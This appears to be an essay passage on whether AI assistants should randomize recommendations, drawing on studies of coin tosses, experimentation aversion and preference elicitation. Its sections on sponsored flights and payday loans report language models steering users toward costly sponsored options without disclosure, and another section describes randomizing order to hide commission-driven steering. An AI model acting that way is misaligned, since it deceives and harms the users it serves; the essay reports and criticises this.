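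Wording also affected the answers. In another version of the crash story, 30% would toss a coin, 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both victims an equal chance, although a coin toss does give them an equal chance. When other participants had to choose one of four random methods, the coin was the most popular. So people seem to accept the principle of equal chances more readily than the act of randomizing, and a developer could get very different survey results by describing the same draw in different words.

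People also accepted a coin toss more readily when they had reason to distrust the person deciding. In the kidney case, they rated its acceptability 3.7 out of 10, but 5.5 if the doctor was related to one of the patients. This fits Stone's argument that lotteries keep bad reasons out of decisions. A developer that earns a commission from one restaurant has a conflict of interest similar to that doctor's.

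### People who mix their choices on purpose

When only their own money is at stake, many people randomize without being told to. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose one gamble from each of several pairs. In one pair, the first gamble paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal odds, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. The students knew that each question would come up three times in a row and that only one randomly selected answer from the main rounds would count. Choosing the first gamble twice and the second once therefore worked like a random draw between them, with two-to-one odds in favor of the first.

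When questions were repeated, 71% of participants changed their answer to at least one. Almost all of these changes came when neither gamble was clearly better. When asked about it at the end, most said they had changed their answers deliberately, typically to hedge. At another point, participants could pay one token, worth five cents, to have a computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

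Agranov and Ortoleva also cite evidence from applicants to German universities, who faced a more serious decision. They had to submit several rankings of where they wanted to study, knowing that only one would count. A significant share submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to. Perhaps people who would never toss a coin to decide where to study will still hedge between their options.

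Researchers disagree about why people vary their answers. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment and found that difficulty and mental load couldn't account for the variation. People varied their answers when the gambles' most striking features, such as the chances of very good and very bad results, conflicted. *Ranges of Randomization* reports that most participants wanted to randomize over wide ranges of values, not just at near-ties. But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the possible explanations and found that most mixed choices were simply variation in what people chose, while few came from a real taste for mixing or an inability to compare the options.

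An assistant should be careful about what it infers when a user alternates between two options. The user may like mixing them, but may also have been in a different mood each time.

### Whether people object to experiments

Developers also add chance for their own purposes when they randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant to see which works better. A 2019 paper by Michelle Meyer and colleagues suggests that people dislike such experiments. In one of its scenarios, described in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety procedures. The director could print them on every doctor's badge, put up posters, or randomly assign patients to doctors using either method and compare infection rates. People rated the comparison as the least appropriate option. The paper's summary, which Collins quotes in *Are randomised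 controlled trials ethical?*, reports similar results across 16 studies with 5,873 participants.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that the effect disappears in the seven scenarios they tested once the statistical analysis is corrected. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the policies in it. This choice of benchmark matters. If half of people disliked the badges and the other half disliked the posters, each policy would get a middling average rating, but everyone would dislike part of the experiment.

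Researchers can address this by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment. Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues did so in 2020 for three of the original scenarios, according to ScienceGate, and reported that people objected to experiments even while approving of both policies. The aversion therefore appears to be real in some cases, but it may not apply to every test.

If users object more to an announced experiment than to an untested change, developers have an incentive to skip the experiment or run it without telling users. They can avoid this problem by asking for volunteers, as in the trial suggested earlier for checking whether an assistant explores enough.

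### Sponsored flights

Users have good reason to want an explanation when an assistant passes over the best option. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid commissions, but didn't require it. The user then asked for help choosing between two similar flights, one of which was sponsored and cost about twice as much.

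Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When users asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. In those cases, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, although they didn't misstate prices or flight times.

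Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests made many of them recommend the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. Newer models have since replaced many of these models, but the experiment shows that a mild suggestion the user never sees can change what an assistant recommends.

Users can partly protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. When users made this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% among the open models and from 53% to zero among OpenAI's. The models evidently could compare the flights fairly, but a user who simply says "book me a flight" doesn't get the benefit of that comparison.

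A policy of occasional surprises would make this kind of steering harder to notice. If an assistant always claims to book the best match, a flight at twice the price looks like a mistake, and the user may complain. If the assistant has said that it sometimes tries something different, the user may take a paid recommendation for harmless exploration.

### How randomness can help with steering

Chance can also be part of a sales technique. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, and colleagues at Stanford and Reddit studied assistants whose goals differ from their users'. The user makes the final decision, but the assistant chooses which options to present, what questions to ask and in what order, without fully knowing the user's tastes. A waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first will persuade some customers, but others will learn to ignore the advice. The researchers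 conclude that the assistant should vary its approach at random.

For example, suppose a company wants users to book restaurant C because C pays it a commission. Some users take the first restaurant they see, while others distrust the first suggestion and take the second. If the company always lists C first and every user is distrustful, C gets no bookings. If it lists C first half the time and second the other half, C gets half the bookings whatever the mix of users. The company randomizes for the same reason a rock-paper-scissors player does, to avoid being predictable.

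Random variation is therefore not evidence that an assistant is impartial. Banchio also argues that fully transparent algorithms are fragile because they are predictable. That is a reason to be cautious about publishing every detail of how an assistant works, but it doesn't justify hiding who pays for recommendations. Users would probably want a method of steering them to fail if it works only while they don't understand it.

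### Asking or inferring

The assistant could avoid some of these problems by asking what the user wants. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, model when this is worthwhile. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them, guesses the others, and gets B of its guesses wrong. The user's score is

U = n − k − B

A question therefore lowers the score by as much as a wrong guess.

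Suppose a dinner has six features, such as spicy or mild and quiet or lively. Nine diners in ten belong to a majority with one set of tastes, and the rest to a minority with the opposite tastes. On each feature, a diner has a 10% chance of differing from their group. If the assistant asks nothing, its best option is to give everyone the majority's dinner. If it asks about one feature and the answer fits the minority, the diner is equally likely to belong to either group, and we assume the assistant then picks the minority's dinner.

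| | Majority diners | Minority diners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 5.4 | 0.6 | 4.92 |
| Ask one question | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Toss a coin between the two dinners | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An assistant that maximizes the average score would ask nothing and give the minority a terrible evening. Asking one question treats both groups equally but makes the majority worse off. Tossing a coin also treats them equally, but both groups do worse than if the assistant had asked. Park and colleagues prove that, in their model, a randomized answer never beats the best fixed one, even when the assistant gives extra weight to the worst-off users. Their measure counts only what people actually get, not whether they had an equal chance, which Broome would consider valuable.

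They also tested the model on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and counted each question as a burden on the user equal to 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average score. As they gave more weight to the worst-off users, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

In the model, each answer serves only one task, but an assistant with a memory can reuse it. If tastes in the dinner example stay the same, asking one question lowers the score by a point once, while better guesses raise the average by 0.18 points every Friday. By the sixth dinner, the total gain exceeds the point lost, so asking is better even for an assistant that aims only to maximize the average. This greatly strengthens the case for asking early and remembering the answer when people make the same choice regularly.

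### Four ways to add chance

An assistant that chooses at random among several options could hide this from the user, tell the user about it, choose this way only if the user has turned on a setting, or ask before each random choice.

A hidden draw has little to recommend it. The user will probably assume that the assistant thinks C is best, and if the assistant confirms this, it is lying. A hidden draw also can't give the user the pleasure of a lucky find, which Kim and colleagues studied, because the user doesn't know luck was involved.

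If the assistant discloses the draw, the user can object or switch to A. But the user still has to trust the company, which could draw repeatedly until C won. To prevent that, the company could publish the options and their number ranges in advance, then use a number it doesn't control, such as the last two digits of the next national lottery result. Numbers from 00 to 32 would mean A, 33 to 65 would mean B, 66 to 98 would mean C, and 99 would mean waiting for the next result. Users could then check every draw, but they couldn't check whether C deserved to be one of the options.

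A setting lets users give permission once for a year of dinners. They could choose no randomness, a random pick among restaurants that rank almost equally, or an occasional unfamiliar place. This suits the finding that people vary widely in how much they value control. The default is hard to choose because many people never open the settings. About half of Keren and Teigen's participants accepted a coin toss for an evening out, so either default would probably displease many users. When in doubt, the developer should leave chance off, because users who want surprises can ask for them, while those who don't may never learn that the setting exists.

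Asking every time gives the user the most control but takes the most effort, and MovieLens members ignored nearly all the prompts they saw. Asking makes more sense when the assistant is considering something that could spoil the evening, such as a first visit to E. When options are nearly tied, a setting and a short note with each booking should be enough.

According to the marketing firm Goodie, OpenAI puts sponsored items below ChatGPT's answers and describes its advertising principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control". If OpenAI keeps to these principles, advertisers shouldn't be able to change the answers. But a travel site that builds its own assistant on a language model writes its own instructions, as in the flight experiment. Users also can't tell from a promise of independence from advertisers whether a company varies its answers for other reasons, such as testing.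 "User control" could reasonably include a way to turn that variation off.

### Medical, legal and financial decisions

If dinner at E is disappointing, the assistant at least learns something it can use next Friday. Someone who takes out one mortgage in their life can't benefit in the same way from an experiment with lenders. The information would mostly help the company and its other customers, so the assistant needs the person's consent, as researchers do in a clinical trial.

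People also expect reasons for serious decisions. Keren and Teigen describe an American judge who flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas, and another who flipped one to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. The Michigan Supreme Court reprimanded the first judge, and the second was censured. In the jail case, critics objected to the method, not the sentence. An assistant that recommends a legal settlement or a treatment should likewise be able to explain its choice, and a random draw won't satisfy many people as an explanation.

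Hidden steering is also most dangerous here. Wu and colleagues had models advise users in financial trouble, with payday lenders among the sponsors. Payday loans can trap people in debt, yet GPT-5.1 recommended such a lender 71% of the time. In Maier and colleagues' version, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 96% of theirs. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison to solve this, since even the cheapest payday loan may be a bad idea.

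Chance still has some uses in serious decisions, such as clinical trials or the allocation of scarce kidneys, where everyone affected can know the rules beforehand. When a patient is choosing between two treatments that doctors consider equally good, the assistant should explain how they differ and ask what matters most to the patient. If the patient still can't decide, they may want to toss a coin, as Levitt's volunteers did. The assistant can offer to toss it but shouldn't do so without asking.
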